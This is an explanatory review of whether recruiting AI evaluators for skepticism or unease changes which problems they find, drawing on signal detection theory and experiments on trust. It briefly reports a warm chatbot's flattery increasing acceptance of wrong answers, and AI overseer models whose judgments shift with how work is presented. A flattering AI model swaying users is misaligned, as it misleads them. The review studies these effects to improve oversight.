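# Choosing skeptical or uneasy evaluators for AI systems and what it does to the problems found

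## What does it mean to choose evaluators by disposition, and how would one know it helped?

AI evaluation, the testing of AI systems for errors, harmful behavior and other problems, is done largely by software and otherwise by people. An evaluator is a person who rates, checks or attacks an AI system to find its problems. Developers usually recruit evaluators for what they know, or for the mix of ages, countries and languages they bring. Evaluators also differ in disposition, meaning a lasting attitude or tendency. Some people trust AI systems readily and others hardly at all. A humanlike voice pleases some listeners and unsettles others, and a few people would be glad to see the system fail. It is an open question whether recruiting for such dispositions changes which problems evaluators find.

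Three effects could make a distrustful evaluator look useful. The evaluator may flag more of everything, including sound output. They may be better at telling flawed output from sound output. Or they may look where others do not, and so report problems that nobody else reports. An employer who only wants more flags could probably get them by asking the current evaluators to be stricter. The second and third effects would be reasons to recruit different people.

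### Who evaluates, and who volunteers

Crowd workers do much of the routine rating, as short paid tasks on platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Specialists evaluate material that requires knowledge of a field. In medicine, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes clinicians who rate a system's answers for accuracy, safety and usefulness under standard guidance, alongside red teamers, who attack the system and try to get past its safeguards. Some red teams are made up of a developer's own staff, and others come from outside. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) includes academic groups, specialist firms and individual experts among the outside groups. *Reality Check* (2025) adds public red teaming, in which ordinary people with no training in attacking AI systems look for failures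 that experts may not anticipate.

People choosing evaluators rarely consider their attitude toward AI. Ahmad and colleagues list professional background, education, gender, age, location and language as factors in assembling a red team. They also want "diverse perspectives and worldviews", which comes closer, but they do not mention trust in AI. *SPHERE* (2025), a standard card for recording how researchers evaluated a system, has one tag for expert evaluators and another for users. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse collections of hostile prompts. Eight of them had people inspect the results. Some hired annotators on Mechanical Turk and others used students or collaborators, but most interviewees reported no specific criterion for choosing them.

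When nobody selects evaluators for attitude, they select themselves, and there is some evidence that this favors people who see less threat in AI. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares responses to the same survey from 1,510 Americans on Prolific and 1,099 in a nationally representative sample, both collected in late 2024. The Prolific group saw less threat in AI, and 64% of them had conversed with a robot or AI, against 29% of the national sample. Differences in age, sex, income, politics and contact with AI did not account for the gap in perceived threat, so a researcher could not expect to remove it by reweighting the sample. The gap in experience may have narrowed since, as AI use has spread. Lower perceived threat is also only a rough proxy for being at ease with AI, since the Prolific group also attributed less of a mind to AI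 and showed less moral concern for it, which does not suggest particular warmth toward it.

Attitudes toward AI may filter such a pool further by affecting who agrees to take part. In *Hybrid Panels*, Romberg, Gummer and colleagues (2026) asked 1,201 Prolific workers in Germany whether they would join a survey panel in which an AI system helps people answer or answers in their place. About 69% said they probably would, compared with 83% for an ordinary panel. Those who were willing had a more positive attitude toward AI than those who were not (a mean of 3.63 against 3.13). The study measured stated willingness rather than actual participation, and answering surveys with an AI is quite different from testing one.

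People who use AI more often also tend to like it more. In the experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants who used AI tools at least weekly rated their conversations with an AI 0.43 standard deviations more useful and 0.49 more enjoyable than less frequent users did.

None of these studies surveyed working evaluators. It is fair to infer that crowd workers who accept AI tasks are more at ease with AI than the public is. Extending this to red teams and safety staff is an assumption, and it could be wrong, because a job that consists of breaking systems might well attract people who expect them to break.

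### Three kinds of recruit

A *skeptic* is an evaluator with low prior trust in AI or automation, as measured by a questionnaire. An *uneasy evaluator* tends to feel uncomfortable with systems that seem human. A *domain adversary* knows a field and has a reason to want the system's failures in it exposed, such as a court interpreter who thinks machine translation endangers defendants. The natural comparison for all three is the *comfortable evaluator*, who trusts, likes or is at ease with the system. One person can fit several of these descriptions, but fitting one doesn't imply fitting another. For example, an accountant may distrust every figure a chatbot produces but not be bothered by its humanlike voice.

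Expertise is the trait most easily confused with disposition, especially in the domain adversary, who by definition has both. If nurses who oppose medical chatbots find more dosage errors than crowd workers do, either their training or their opposition could explain the result. The informative comparison is with nurses who welcome the chatbots. Work on human oversight does consider traits other than expertise. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) lists "fitting intentions" separately from necessary expertise in its profile of a human operator, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) names motivation alongside knowledge and skills. Motivation and intention cover part of what a domain adversary brings, but not a skeptic's low trust or an uneasy evaluator's discomfort.

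Disposition is also distinct from demographic group, though recruiting for one will tend to change the mix of the other. Romberg and colleagues found that Germans who were unlikely to join an AI-supported panel had less favorable attitudes toward AI, but were also more often women and further to the political left. A team of skeptics recruited from that group might find different problems because of its members' politics or experience of sexism rather than their distrust of AI.

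An instruction tells evaluators how to behave during a task. Red teamers adopt an adversarial mindset because the job requires it, whatever they privately think of AI. An incentive influences behavior through rewards. *STAR* (2024) warns that red teamers drift toward familiar or easily exploitable weaknesses, and that rewards for easily identifiable harms can strengthen the drift. A practitioner who spoke to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues worried that anonymous crowd workers rush to earn credits. A bounty for each confirmed failure would give even a comfortable evaluator a reason to look for failures. A domain adversary already has a reason before anyone offers a bounty, and looks for failures in one particular field.

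To attribute a difference in results to disposition, one would measure evaluators' attitudes beforehand and compare people of similar expertise and background, giving them all the same instructions, pay and material.

### Suspicion and discernment

The usual tool for separating suspicion from discernment is signal detection theory, a statistical model of how people pick out a signal from noise. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose applying it to people who look for errors in AI output, including unfair decisions as well as inaccurate ones.

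The model assumes that every output gives the evaluator an impression of how wrong it looks, on a single scale. Sound outputs mostly land low on the scale and flawed ones higher, but the bell curves for the two groups overlap. The evaluator picks a cut-off and flags whatever lands above it. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out the basic version, in which both curves have the same width. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between their means in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the evaluator cannot tell flawed output from sound. The *threshold*, written c, describes how much evidence of a problem the evaluator needs before flagging an output.

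A test yields both quantities from two rates. The *hit rate* H is the share of flawed outputs that the evaluator flags, and the *false-alarm rate* F is the share of sound outputs that the evaluator flags. The function z, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

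A c of 0 puts the cut-off midway between the two curves. A positive c means the evaluator is reluctant to flag problems, and a negative c means the evaluator flags them readily.

Take 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are flawed, and three evaluators who check them all. The figures are illustrative.

| Evaluator | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flaws caught | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
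| Comfortable evaluator | 60% | 5% | 60 | 45 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Skeptic with a lower threshold | 80% | 14.5% | 80 | about 131 | 1.90 | 0.11 |
| More discerning skeptic | 80% | 5% | 80 | 45 | 2.49 | 0.40 |

Both skeptics find 80 problems, so the difference between them shows only when someone sorts their flags. The low-threshold skeptic raises 211 flags, of which 38% are right, and the discerning skeptic raises 125, of which 64% are right. The comfortable evaluator could match the low-threshold skeptic by flagging at a milder level of doubt, but no change of threshold would be enough to match the discerning skeptic, who sees a difference that the comfortable evaluator misses.

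In the last column, the discerning skeptic has a lower c than the comfortable evaluator, although both wrongly flag exactly 5% of sound outputs. This happens because c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, which moves when flawed outputs stand out more clearly. Comparisons of evaluators with different sensitivity should therefore include the false-alarm rate as well as c.

A lower threshold is sometimes the right one. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives the standard result that the best threshold depends on how common the signals are and how good or bad each outcome is. In the example, the low-threshold skeptic catches 20 more flaws than the comfortable evaluator but raises about 86 more false alarms, or 4.3 for each extra flaw. That trade is worthwhile if a missed flaw means a wrong drug dose and a false alarm takes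 two minutes of a pharmacist's time. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs were flawed, the skeptic would catch 2 more flaws and raise about 94 more false alarms, or about 47 for each extra flaw. Indiscriminate suspicion is therefore worse for a developer whose system seldom fails than for one whose system fails often.

An overseer's threshold for rejecting work can shift a great deal while its detection of errors barely changes, as an experiment with language models shows. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models review restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. The researchers varied how detailed an account of its own checking came with each recommendation. Across the five overseers, the hit rate rose only from 99.3% with no account to 100% with the most detailed one. In the most susceptible overseer, wrongful rejection of correct recommendations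 rose from 58% to 96%, yet a score based on hits alone would have rated it excellent throughout. The experiment is not evidence of how human skeptics behave, but hits and false alarms are calculated the same way for people and models.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether a rejection named the criterion that the recommendation violated, and 98% of the catches did. The same check would suit human skeptics, since a person who flags most outputs will flag many flawed ones for the wrong reason. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses signal detection theory to model checking tasks, for tests of how well job candidates work with an AI assistant. Without a penalty for false alarms, a candidate could earn full marks on such a task by rejecting everything.

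To measure d′, the experimenter must know which flaws the test material contains. The usual solution is to plant known flaws, called *seeded errors*, and count hits and misses. This method works well for checking figures that an AI system has extracted. The flaws must be hard enough to find that evaluators can differ. In the study by Chen and colleagues, overseers could always see the evidence against each bad recommendation and caught nearly every error, which left little room for one overseer to detect more than another. There must also be enough flaws. With 20 seeded errors, the measured hit rate typically differs from a true rate of 60% by about 11 percentage points through chance alone, which could hide most of the gap between the comfortable evaluator and the skeptics. If the two bell curves differ in width, d′ can also change when only the threshold has moved. Researchers can test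 for unequal widths by asking evaluators how confident they are instead of asking for a yes or no.

For some problems, people disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Langer and colleagues note that detecting unfairness requires first choosing a standard of fairness. Practitioners who spoke to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues could not always say whether a response was harmful, for instance when a model answered a question about bomb-making with fictional instructions that would not work. A skeptic who flags that answer may have a low threshold or a different view of harm, and one cannot tell which from the two rates.

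### Coverage

Signal detection theory fits people who judge a fixed set of outputs, but red teamers help create the set they judge. According to Ahmad and colleagues, red teamers write the prompts that test the model and also judge its responses. Hit and false-alarm rates can describe the judging, but they leave out problems that stay hidden because nobody wrote a prompt that would have exposed them.

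*Coverage*, the share of all existing problems that a panel finds at least once, takes these into account. Suppose, again for illustration, that a system has obvious problems and subtle ones. A comfortable evaluator finds each obvious problem with probability 0.5 and each subtle one with probability 0.05. For a skeptic, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3. A pair misses a problem only when both members miss it. If they find problems independently, two comfortable evaluators both miss a subtle problem with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, so they cover about 10% of the subtle problems.

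| Pair | Obvious problems covered | Subtle problems covered |
|---|---|---|
| Two comfortable evaluators | 75% | 10% |
| One comfortable evaluator and one skeptic | 70% | 34% |
| Two skeptics | 64% | 51% |

Replacing one of two comfortable evaluators with a skeptic lowers coverage of obvious problems by 5 points and raises coverage of subtle ones by about 24. Whether the total rises depends on the system's ratio of obvious to subtle problems. Two comfortable evaluators find the most problems overall if that ratio is above about 4.75 to 1, and two skeptics find the most if it is below about 2.9 to 1. The mixed pair finds the most only between those ratios, so the example doesn't support mixing in general. It does show that a skeptic can be worth adding despite finding fewer problems alone. At a ratio of 4 to 1, a skeptic alone finds 38% of all problems and a comfortable evaluator alone finds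 41%, yet the mixed pair finds slightly more than the comfortable pair.

The assumption of independence matters a lot here. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, showed for software testing that the value of a combination depends on how good each technique is and on the dependence between them. Some dependence arises even when evaluators never confer, because some problems are hard for all evaluators of the same kind. If half of 100 problems in the example are obvious, a comfortable evaluator finds 27.5% of the 100 on average. From that average alone, a planner would expect two such evaluators to find 47% between them, but they find 42% because both tend to miss the same subtle problems. The mixed pair finds 52%, compared with an expected 53%. Less is lost to overlap when a new evaluator's blind spots differ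 from those of the panel.

A *unique find* is a real problem that only one evaluator, or one kind of evaluator, reports. Unique finds seem like direct evidence that someone looked where others did not, and they are common. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, in *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, had four evaluators analyze the same four videotaped sessions of people using a product. All four found 20% of the 93 problems, and 46% were on only one evaluator's list. In *Usability Evaluation for Online Professional Search in the Dutch Archaeology Domain* (2021), 18 of 31 problems with a search tool were each reported by only one category of user. New problems had nearly stopped appearing after the fifth person, until the panel's only commercial excavation archaeologist raised two more.

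Such counts need a baseline, because chance alone produces many unique finds. The two comfortable evaluators in the example are identical, yet of the roughly 42 problems they find among the 100, about 30 appear on only one of their lists. A new find from a skeptic who joins a panel is therefore very weak evidence that skepticism helped. The fair test is whether a skeptic adds more than another comfortable evaluator would have added with the same time and money.

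*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested AI models on 95 known software vulnerabilities and compared using several models with running one model several times. One pass from each of the four leading models found 68 of the vulnerabilities on average, while four passes from the best single model found 65, so using different models added only 3. Comparing the four models with a single pass from one model would have made variety look far more valuable, because one pass finds on average only 68% of what the same model finds in four.

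The 95 flaws also gave the benchmark a true total to measure against, which most evaluations lack. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), a study of the same kind of bug-hunting, the total was the 265 flaws that at least one model found and outside checks confirmed. The best model found 60% of them, and 38 were each found by only one model. The total leaves out flaws that every model missed, so 60% overstates the best model's coverage. A panel of people who share a blind spot would overstate its coverage in the same way.

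The usefulness of a dissenting evaluator also depends on what the panel is for. *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026), a study of AI agents as evaluators, distinguishes scoring reliably from discovering problems. When a panel averages its scores, each extra judge reduces the noise by less than the one before, and a skeptic with unusual standards may only pull the average down. But a panel that pools the problems its members find keeps those that only the skeptic found.

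Pooling evaluators' flags also keeps the skeptic's mistakes. In the checking example, two independent comfortable evaluators would together catch 84 of the 100 flawed outputs and wrongly flag about 88 sound ones. Replacing one of them with the low-threshold skeptic would raise the number caught to 92 and the false alarms to about 169. Using the discerning skeptic instead would also catch 92, but the false alarms would stay at about 88.

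## Do people who distrust AI catch more of its errors?

In the largest experiment on this question, people who disliked AI caught somewhat more of its errors and also rejected slightly more of its correct output. In smaller experiments, distrustful people also accepted fewer wrong answers from an AI. Findings are mixed on whether they are any better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the result depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong.

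### Checking emissions figures

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 3,187 US residents on Prolific a six-item questionnaire about their attitudes toward AI and automation. A week later they invited the same people to a seemingly unrelated job. Because the questionnaire came first, people's performance in the job could not have influenced their answers. Only 1,230 of them took the job, so the researchers added 1,554 Prolific workers who had not answered the questionnaire, for a total of 2,784. The study's findings about attitudes come only from the 1,230 people who did both.

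Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure for a particular year and category of emissions, "according to the AI", and the participant marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually prepared the figures by hand. They imitated mistakes that language models had made on such tables: a value from the wrong year or category, a garbled number, or a value that broke the rules for what counts as company emissions. Experts had already established the right answers.

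The experiment varied three conditions independently in a 2×2×2 design. The first three figures were either all right or all wrong. Some participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, and others only had to reject it. Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored only the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

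Participants with less favorable attitudes toward AI accepted fewer wrong figures, rejected more correct ones and were more accurate overall. Beck (2025) reports the size of these differences in *Improving Annotation Quality*, a doctoral dissertation that contains an earlier version of the study. Compared with the less favorable half of the participants, the more favorable half had about 1.4 times the odds of accepting a wrong figure (a log-odds difference of 0.323), where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Their odds of rejecting a correct figure and their odds of judging a figure correctly were each about 11% lower (log-odds differences of −0.117 and −0.121).

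The rates these coefficients imply depend on the type of participant. The table uses the regression's reference case, an Asian American woman under 35 who was among the fastest quarter of participants, saw three correct figures first, could not earn a bonus and did not have to type in corrections. The rates are calculated from Beck's coefficients, and d′ (sensitivity) and c (threshold) from the rates.

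| Group | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less favorable half | 68% | 37% | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| More favorable half | 61% | 35% | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Did not take the questionnaire | 63% | 37% | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The skeptics here are just the less favorable half of the sample, and may include people who feel neutral about AI. They had a lower threshold and slightly better sensitivity than the more favorable half. They judged 66% of the figures correctly, compared with 63% for the more favorable half. The lower threshold explains only a small part of that gap. If the more favorable half had flagged as readily as the skeptics but kept their own sensitivity, they would have judged about 64% correctly. The difference in sensitivity (d′) is still small, at about 0.13, compared with 0.59 in the illustrative example of the comfortable evaluator and the more discerning skeptic.

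These rates combine figures of very different difficulty. Participants caught 82% of the garbled numbers and about 77% of the values from a wrong year or category, but only 31% of the values that broke the definition rules. Only 21% correctly judged one accurate figure from a BlackBerry report, because doing so required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. The design implies that this was one of the three correct figures that counted. If so, it added about 26 percentage points to the overall false-alarm rate, and the comparison of false alarms is weak evidence of how skeptics treat ordinary correct output.

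The high proportion of errors also favored the skeptics. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, and few systems in use fail that often. If the rates in the table held as errors became rarer, the skeptics would judge more outputs correctly than the favorable half only when more than about 27% of outputs were flawed. Among 1,000 outputs, 100 of them flawed, the skeptics would catch about 7 more flaws and raise about 24 more false alarms.

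In the journal version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) describe attitudes as the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. But in the regression in Beck's dissertation, attitude predicted accuracy better than sex or age did, while the differences between some ethnic groups, and between the fastest quarter of participants and everyone else, were larger than the effect of attitude. For the skeptic in the table, moving from the fastest quarter to the next one would raise the hit rate from 68% to 79% and add only about 2 points of false alarms. On these numbers, an employer would gain more by avoiding people who rush than people who like AI.

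Two of the experimental conditions, the bonus and the three wrong figures at the start, made no meaningful difference to how well participants did afterwards. Having to type in a correction made people reject fewer figures. It reduced wrongful rejections by 0.239 in log-odds, about twice as much as a favorable attitude did. A small change to the form could therefore offset some of a skeptic's readiness to flag figures.

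The people who never took the questionnaire missed errors about as often as the favorable half. Beck and colleagues regard them as the kind of annotators a typical job in the United States would attract. This fits the earlier evidence that Prolific workers see less threat in AI than the public does, but nobody measured this group's attitudes. Beck and colleagues also suggest that AI researchers may overlook errors when they evaluate systems themselves, since they probably like AI more than most people do. That worry is reasonable, but the experiment tested crowd workers, who know much less than AI researchers about how the systems fail.

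### Trust in a chatbot that is right half the time

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three randomly chosen questions and wrong for the other three. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or consult another AI. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

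Each additional standard deviation of trust in chatbots lowered a participant's log-odds of answering correctly by 0.37 when the chatbot was wrong and raised them by 0.54 when it was right. Over all questions the effect was 0.06, which is not significantly different from zero, so trusting participants gained about as much from believing the chatbot's correct answers as they lost from believing its wrong ones.

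Correct answers are an imperfect measure of catching errors, because a person who rejects the chatbot's wrong answer may choose another wrong option. Agreement with the chatbot is closer to an evaluator's decision about whether to flag an output. An additional standard deviation of trust raised the log-odds of agreement by 0.71 when the chatbot was wrong and by 0.54 when it was right, so distrustful participants rejected more wrong answers and more right ones, by similar amounts. The difference of 0.17 is smaller than its standard error, which is roughly 0.27 if the two estimates are independent. These results are what one would expect if distrust only made people more willing to reject any answer, though a study of this size could easily miss a modest improvement in telling wrong answers from right ones.

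Suspicion about a particular question had a similar effect. When participants thought a question was hard for a chatbot, they were much more likely to reject its answer, whether it was right or wrong, and their judgments were slightly less accurate overall.

Participants who trusted chatbots less were more likely to open ordinary websites, while those who trusted them more were more likely to put further questions to the chatbot whose answer was in doubt. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did. But participants who visited more of these sites were not more accurate. Yazan and colleagues suggest that participants often stopped once they had found a single source that agreed with the chatbot. Such sources were easy to find because the researchers had chosen the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. The skeptics' extra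 checking might have improved their accuracy on questions where the web is more reliable.

People who generally opened more pages from other AI tools were more accurate, but they were no more accurate on the questions for which they opened more of these pages than usual. Their accuracy may therefore be due to other traits of people who consult several AI tools, rather than to the consulting itself.

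Knowledge of chatbots seemed more likely than distrust to help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured chatbot literacy by asking participants how familiar they were with seven topics related to AI and chatbots. An additional standard deviation of literacy raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.41 when the chatbot was wrong. When the chatbot was right, the estimated effect was −0.15, which was not statistically significant. The overall gain of 0.14 was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064). Literate participants did not check other sources significantly more often, so they may have been better at judging what they read.

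A recruiter who turned away everyone with high trust in chatbots would probably lose some of the people who know them best. Participants who used chatbots more often tended to know more about them (a correlation of 0.41) and also to trust them more (0.33).

A serious weakness of the study is that participants reported their trust after the task. Those who had just noticed several wrong answers, or mistaken correct answers for errors, had good reason to report low trust. One participant justified their distrust by saying that chatbots "were mostly wrong". Experience during the task could therefore produce the whole pattern, even if prior trust did not affect anyone's answers. Beck and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring attitudes a week before the task.

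Yazan and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to a neutral chatbot or a warm one. The warm chatbot gave the same answers in friendlier language, with emojis, and began with "Amazing question!" Participants agreed with its wrong answers more often than with the neutral chatbot's (by 0.72 in log-odds, p = 0.030). The estimate for right answers was almost the same (0.66, p = 0.057), so warmth may make people more willing to accept anything the chatbot tells them, although the researchers emphasize that the effect was significant only for wrong answers. Warmth did not significantly change participants' accuracy.

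Because the assignment was random, the warmth result is better evidence of cause and effect than the trust result. It shows that a system's manner can influence how readily people accept its answers. Few participants seem to have noticed this. Only seven mentioned warmth when they explained how they decided whom to believe, and four of those considered it a bad sign.

### When rejecting the AI is the mistake

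Skeptics seem to have a clearer advantage in one study that calculated d′ directly. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) showed 295 people 80 faces and asked whether each was real or made by AI. Each face came with guidance that participants believed was from either an AI or other people. Among those who thought the guidance came from an AI, people with more positive attitudes toward AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Among those who thought it came from other people, participants who trusted others more did no worse.

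However, the guidance was right for exactly half of the faces, so in a choice between two options it contained no information and the best strategy was to ignore it. People who dislike AI may have had higher d′ simply because they paid it less attention. The study's d′ also measures how well people judged faces, not how well they told good guidance from bad. As in the chatbot study, participants reported their attitudes after the task, although nobody had told them that half of the guidance was wrong.

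An experiment with a supposed lie detector shows what happens when the AI is much better than the people checking it. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had 373 participants judge written accounts, some containing lies, of events such as car accidents and missed work deadlines. Participants saw the AI's verdict on each account before giving their own on the same scale. The AI was right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other.

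The researchers measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen truthful account receives a more trusting rating than a randomly chosen deceptive one, so 0.5 is chance. The better AI scored 0.90 on its own, but participants who saw its verdicts scored 0.76. If the two bell curves of signal detection theory have the same width, d′ was about 1.8 for the AI and 1.0 for the participants. With the weaker AI, participants scored 0.57, which was not significantly better than the AI's own 0.54.

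Participants who thought they were better at the task than the AI departed further from its verdicts (a rank correlation of 0.34). This resembles skepticism, but Loconte and colleagues did not select participants for distrust and asked for this opinion only after the task. Much of the disagreement may also have come from attitudes toward people. On a 100-point scale, participants moved the AI's lie verdicts an average of 19 points toward truthfulness but its truth verdicts only 5 points toward deception. The researchers note that people tend to assume others are honest and that calling someone a liar has negative social consequences.

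In the experiments on emissions figures, chatbots and faces, the AI was wrong about half the time, so a person could do well by doubting it. The lie detector was wrong 11% of the time, and doubting it made people's judgments considerably worse. Unlike a decision-maker, an evaluator looks for the few failures and may not mind rejecting some good output to find them, but even then, rejecting output at random doesn't help.

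### Skeptical professionals

Professionals with reservations about AI can still leave its mistakes uncorrected. For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Each teacher saw one piece of student work and a list of which of its five answers were correct. The work deserved either 8 or 2, so the proposed grade was always three points off. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and others that an AI had.

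When the proposed grade was too low, teachers who believed it came from an AI gave grades about 1.6 points from the fair one on average, compared with about 1.4 points for teachers who believed it came from a colleague. Adjusting for teachers' characteristics put the estimated difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed grade was too high, whether it was labeled as an AI's or a colleague's made no significant difference.

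On average, these teachers did not favor grading by AI. On a scale from −5 to +5, they averaged −1.03 on willingness to let AI grade and −1.33 on whether it was ethically acceptable. They were close to neutral on whether AI could grade fairly. Their unfavorable average attitude evidently did not keep them from deferring to an AI grade that was plainly too low.

The averages don't show whether the more skeptical teachers corrected more than their colleagues did, but some results suggest they did. When the grade was too high, teachers who thought less of the grader's ability and fairness came closer to the right grade. When it was too low, teachers who were confident with technology showed the clearest extra deference to AI, at 0.49 points, though the differences between subgroups were uncertain. The researchers attribute most of the deference to a belief that the AI was more able than the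 colleague, but this explanation is less convincing because they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability lower.

The teachers' comments suggest why someone might disapprove of AI grading but still trust an AI to count correct answers reliably. About three-quarters of those who expressed reservations raised moral concerns, for example that an AI would not take a student's illness or family circumstances into account, while only a quarter mentioned technical limits. A questionnaire meant to find people who will catch errors should therefore ask whether they expect the system to be accurate, not only whether they approve of it. The experiment cannot show whether skepticism also leads teachers to reject correct grades, because every proposed grade was wrong.

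Research on financial auditors distinguishes two kinds of skepticism. *Development of a Scale to Measure Professional Skepticism* (Hurtt, 2010) presents a 30-item questionnaire covering six characteristics, including a questioning mind, suspension of judgment and a search for knowledge. A person who scores highly waits for evidence before believing or disbelieving a client. Others think an auditor should begin with presumptive doubt, which means presuming some carelessness or dishonesty from the start. *Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (Quadackers, Groot and Wright, 2014) compared the two kinds among 96 auditors in the Netherlands, using low trust in other people as the measure of presumptive doubt. Presumptive doubt predicted skeptical judgments better than Hurtt's scale did, especially when the client's control environment was risky.

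A skeptical judgment is not necessarily correct. Low trust in AI resembles presumptive doubt, so measures of it may be good at finding people who need little evidence to call something an error. A scale like Hurtt's might be better at finding people who examine the evidence carefully, but that would need testing on AI output.

### Familiar users and trusting people

Some of the people who are best at judging AI output use AI a great deal. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had annotators read 300 articles and decide whether a person or an AI had written each one. The majority verdict of five frequent users was wrong about only one article. They could not have done this by labeling every article AI-written, because people had written some of them.

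Recognizing that an AI wrote a text is different from finding mistakes in it, and people can use a tool often without trusting it. Still, the result suggests that familiarity can greatly improve sensitivity, as chatbot literacy may have done in the study by Yazan and colleagues. People who avoid AI because they distrust it have fewer chances to learn what its output usually looks like and where it tends to go wrong.

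In a related study of lie detection, *Not Pollyannas*, Carter and Weber (2010) showed participants videos of job interviews in which some of the applicants lied. Participants who generally trusted other people detected the lies better than less trusting participants did. This may be because trusting people deal with others more openly and so get more practice at reading them. Trust in people is a different trait from trust in AI, so the finding does not predict how skeptics will check a chatbot's answers, but it is evidence against the assumption that a suspicious person must be good at detecting deception.

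### From correlation to recruitment

All these results on attitudes are correlations. Nobody assigned participants to trust or distrust AI, and none of the studies compared a panel recruited for skepticism with an ordinary one. Beck and colleagues come closest to isolating attitude, since they measured it in advance and adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. They did not adjust for education, skill with numbers or experience of using AI. Someone who reads tables carefully may have caught AI mistakes at work and come to distrust AI. In that case, carefulness would explain both the distrust and the better performance. Persuading a careless person to distrust AI would then make them flag more of its output without making them more discerning.

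If careful people tend to be skeptical, recruiters can find them by hiring skeptics, even if distrust itself doesn't help people catch errors. But skepticism and care must also be correlated among the applicants, and they may not be. A developer that already tests applicants on sample errors may learn nothing more from their attitudes. Among specialists, differences in attitude could be unimportant compared with knowledge of the field. Beck and colleagues warn that experts may behave differently from crowd workers.

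Recruitment can also change who takes part and what they report. Participants in the emissions study had no reason to misstate their attitudes, but applicants who learn that an employer wants skeptics may pretend to be skeptical. Of the people who took the questionnaire, 39% went on to do the task, and the skeptics among them had not been told that AI would be a selection criterion. The earlier German survey found that people with less favorable attitudes were less willing to join a panel that uses AI, so a job advertised as testing AI may attract an unusual group of skeptics, or very few.

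The best available estimate of the gain if the correlation did carry over fully comes from comparing the less favorable half in the emissions study with the workers who joined without taking the questionnaire. In the reference case, the skeptics would catch about 68 of every 100 errors instead of 63, with almost the same false-alarm rate. A researcher could test whether recruitment achieves this by measuring the attitudes of a large pool of applicants, then forming some panels at random from the whole pool and others from its most skeptical members. All the panels would check the same material, with errors about as rare as in the system's normal output.

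## What do people who feel uneasy around humanlike systems notice?

People can trust a chatbot's figures and still dislike it when the chatbot says it cares about its users. This discomfort might help an evaluator notice flattery or invented feelings, which fact-checking would miss. The evidence for this is indirect, because psychologists have mostly measured how people feel rather than what faults they find. They know a fair amount about which machines unsettle people and somewhat less about which people are most unsettled.

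### From humanlike faces to humanlike minds

In 1970 Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more the more human they look, but only up to a point. When a robot looks almost human, its remaining nonhuman features become disturbing, and liking falls sharply. Liking recovers once the robot looks just like a real person. This dip is called the *uncanny valley*. *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* (Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues, 2015) found inconsistent evidence for the general idea, but some support for a version in which unease comes from a mismatch between human and artificial features.

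Strait, Floerke and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Uncanny*, showed 72 people 60 photographs of robots and humans. On average, participants rated the eeriness of figures that looked nearly but not typically human at 5.05, compared with 2.50 for mechanical-looking robots and 1.26 for ordinary people. The nearly human group included robots with mismatched parts, such as a humanlike head on a mechanical body, and people wearing whole-eye black contact lenses. Participants found the people in contact lenses about as eerie as the mismatched robots (6.05 and 6.09). Appearance alone can therefore make an evaluator strongly uneasy.

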